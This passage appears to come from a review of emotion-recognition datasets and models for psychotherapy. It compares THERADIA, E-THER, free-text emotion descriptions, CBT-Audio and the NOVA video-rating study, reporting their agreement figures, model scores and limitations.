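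The researchers kept the five emotion labels that met their standards for frequency and agreement in both age groups: relaxed, interested, frustrated, annoyed and surprised. None of these is in the usual four-emotion version of IEMOCAP. Raters seldom used "sad", and their agreement on when it applied was no better than chance. The exercises may have given people little reason to be sad, so this result doesn't show that the label would fail in psychotherapy.

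The table shows how well models predicted the ratings of the young adults when trained on other young adults. The scores are average concordance correlations, where 1 is perfect.

| What the model predicts | Sound | Transcript | Sound, transcript and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of the five emotions | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Appraisals, one rating per clip | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Appraisals, rated continuously | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

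Appraisals were easier to predict than emotions with all three inputs, but appraisals rated once per clip had no advantage with sound alone, which is a serious limitation for software that only analyses the voice. Part of the advantage may come from more consistent ratings, because raters agreed more on the appraisals (average correlation 0.42) than on the five emotions (0.24).

Fournier and colleagues then trained models on one age group and tested them on the other, treating scores below about 0.1 as no better than chance. They measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For emotion labels, the evidence favoured chance-level performance by 19 to 1 when they tested on young adults and was inconclusive when they tested on older adults. For appraisals rated once per clip, the evidence favoured better-than-chance performance by 57 to 1 for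 young adults and 14 to 1 for older adults.

Appraisals therefore remained somewhat predictable when the age group changed, while emotion labels fell to near chance. There was strong evidence that the drop was similar for both kinds of rating, and emotion labels ended lower because they started lower. Training on both age groups did no better than training on the test group alone.

### Mismatch between words and expression

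Therapists pay attention when patients' words and expressions don't match. *E-THER* (Tahir, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) labels such mismatches in conversations between 18 volunteers and a clinical psychologist. The recordings total about five hours and contain 789 pairs of turns. The psychologist followed person-centred therapy, in which the therapist avoids giving advice and helps clients explore their own feelings.

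Three trained raters marked each pair as having no mismatch, "minimizing" (the face shows more emotion than the words express) or "contradiction" (the two conflict, as when someone smiles while describing a sad event). They found a mismatch in 161 pairs, or 20.4%. A psychologist reviewed 100 pairs and agreed with the raters in 92% of cases on whether there was a mismatch, a kappa of 0.76. That is high for emotion labels, but it measures agreement only on a yes-or-no question.

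The definition of minimizing is less clear than these figures suggest. In the paper's main example, a client talks about being distressed while her face stays mostly neutral, which is the reverse of the written definition. The difference matters to a therapist because a tearful client who says she is fine may be hiding something, while a client who describes her distress with a blank face may feel detached from it or simply have an inexpressive face.

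E-THER's mismatch labels mark conflicts between the client's words and face, but don't cover the voice. The models receive a single video frame for each reply. If a client said "I'm fine" in a flat voice, it would count as a mismatch only if her face contradicted her words.

Tahir and colleagues used the data to train models to write empathic replies, giving examples with a mismatch up to twice the weight of others. They tested the models on 60 pairs from two conversations. When trained without the extra weight, one model scored significantly lower on one of four measures, and the other's scores did not change significantly. These measures partly count phrases such as "that makes sense", so they show little about whether a model can detect a mismatch.

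Haydarov, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Psychotherapy*, did include the voice. They collected 1,441 videos of role-played therapy and used existing emotion models to estimate valence (V) and arousal (A) separately from the patient's voice and face. They flagged a mismatch when

max(|V_voice − V_face|, |A_voice − A_face|) > 0.5

This requires no human labels, but a mismatch may only mean that one of the models was wrong. Speech emotion models make many mistakes with real patients, so false alarms would probably be common in a clinic.

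Haydarov and colleagues added the flags to the transcripts they gave to language models. Psychologists rated the resulting replies 0.45 points more empathic on a five-point scale than replies based on the transcript alone. Adding ordinary emotion names raised the ratings by 0.44 points, so the flags had no clear advantage over the labels they were meant to improve on.

### Emotion in the speaker's own words

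People can also describe their emotions in their own words. For *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (Tanaka, Uehara and colleagues, 2026), 199 Japanese crowdworkers held 1,002 text chats in which one person described an experience linked to a given emotion, such as a frightening near-accident. Right after every message, both people wrote down what they were feeling or intending, which produced 10,020 descriptions of felt emotion. A description can include a cause or a mixture of emotions, such as anger and sadness at being misunderstood.

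Because free text is harder to score than a label, the researchers used a language model to split each description into separate claims and check which of them the speaker's own description supported. On an F1 measure, which penalizes both missed and unsupported claims, GPT-4.1 scored 14.0% and a Llama model trained on the dataset scored 14.3%. Without examples to follow, GPT-4.1 recovered 42% of what people had written, but the speakers' descriptions supported only 15% of its claims, because it made more than three claims per message while people made about 1.4.

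The scoring is strict. If a person writes only "I am angry" and the model answers that she is angry at being misunderstood, the model gets no credit. Even allowing for this, the scores are so low that the models must often have failed to infer what people said they felt.

The dataset contains no voices or therapy sessions, and a patient could hardly stop to write after every sentence. She could instead listen to parts of a session afterwards and describe what she had felt. El-Tawil and colleagues suspected that actors who rated themselves from recordings judged partly as outside observers, and a patient's delayed descriptions might have the same problem.

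### Video ratings of real patients

The strongest clinical test in this group uses the face instead of the voice. *Validation and application of the Non-Verbal Behavior Analyzer* (Terhürne, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) uses videos of 183 patients, one session each, from an outpatient clinic in Germany. Most had depression, anxiety or related problems. The researchers excluded people with a main diagnosis of schizophrenia, so the study doesn't show how the software handles the flat expression common in that illness.

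Four psychology graduates with 30 hours of training rated valence and arousal continuously. The researchers trained models on 55 of the videos in the NOVA software and tested them on 50 others. The best model used facial movements and head position. Its scores correlated only loosely with the human ratings, at 0.37 for valence and 0.44 for arousal.

The researchers then averaged the model's valence and arousal scores over each session for 128 patients and compared them with ratings made afterwards. Patients and therapists had each rated how sad, ashamed, anxious, angry, satisfied, energetic and relaxed the patient had felt. The model's scores did not correlate significantly with any of the patients' ratings. Of the 14 correlations with therapists' ratings (seven emotions on two scales), four were significant: valence with sadness (−0.18), shame (−0.23) and anxiety (−0.21), and arousal with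 relaxation (−0.19). About one would be expected by chance, so four is more than expected, but each explains at most about 5% of the variation in the ratings.

Terhürne and colleagues expected this pattern because the software learned from outside observers. They add that many patients find it hard to recognise their own emotions, so self-reports may be a poor test. Even if that is true, it doesn't show the software is right when it disagrees with a patient. Averaging a whole session into one number may also have hidden a connection, since a patient who cried for five minutes could still have an ordinary average.

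The software did tend to score sessions as more negative in valence (a correlation of −0.23) and higher in arousal (0.18) when patients described them as more emotionally involving. Patients were reporting how strongly the session affected them, not which emotion they felt.

More negative valence was also associated with worse anxiety symptoms in the same session and two sessions later, but the association one session later fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). Valence did not predict depression at any point. Terhürne and colleagues suggest that depressed people show less emotion outwardly. If so, this kind of software may not easily detect a steady low mood, which is one of the main things a therapist would want to follow.

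### Which faults remain

The table compares the five main options. "Outcome" means something outside the labels themselves, such as symptoms or how patients felt after a session.

| Option | What is rated | Who rates it | Whose speech | Outcome tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT-Audio | Distress, 1 to 5 | GPT-audio, with five experts checking 194 turns | Performers playing patients | None |
| THERADIA | 23 emotions and five appraisals | Six trained students | Young and older adults doing exercises with an assistant | None |
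| E-THER | Mismatch between words and face | Three trained raters, with a psychologist checking 100 pairs | 18 volunteers talking to a psychologist | None |
| Free-text descriptions | Felt emotion, in any words | The people in the conversation | Crowdworkers in text chats, with no voice | None |
| NOVA | Valence and arousal, moment by moment | Four trained graduates, then software | 183 therapy patients, from video without sound | Patients' and therapists' ratings, anxiety and depression |

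CBT-Audio replaces emotion names with a scale that can track a patient through a session, and it includes longer turns than IEMOCAP or MELD. Like them, it relies on performers and on perceived emotion, and it has the further problem that a model wrote its labels. A clinic could avoid these problems by having clinicians rate its own recordings on the scale, but the experts' moderate agreement suggests that each turn would need several raters.

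THERADIA uses no scripts or actors, though it provokes some of the emotion. Its appraisals include whether a person feels able to cope, which matters in therapy, but its labels come from outside observers who watch short clips. E-THER records real conversations with a psychologist and can mark a feeling that the client doesn't put into words. But its raters have to see that feeling in the face, so they would record no mismatch if the client hid the emotion completely.

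Of these options, only free-text descriptions get their labels from the people who had the emotions. They also remove the fixed list of labels and the majority vote, but they leave out the voice. NOVA's training data come from real patients and preserve changes over time, though its labels still record what observers perceived.

Existing recordings could combine some of these strengths. The German clinic's rooms have microphones as well as cameras, and it routinely collects symptom scores and ratings of the patient's emotions from both patient and therapist. Researchers there could run a speech model on the audio and compare its output with the patients' own ratings without labelling any clips. Because those ratings cover whole sessions, researchers could check whether the model detects that a patient was sad during a session, but not whether it detects the minute in which a patient became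 frightened.
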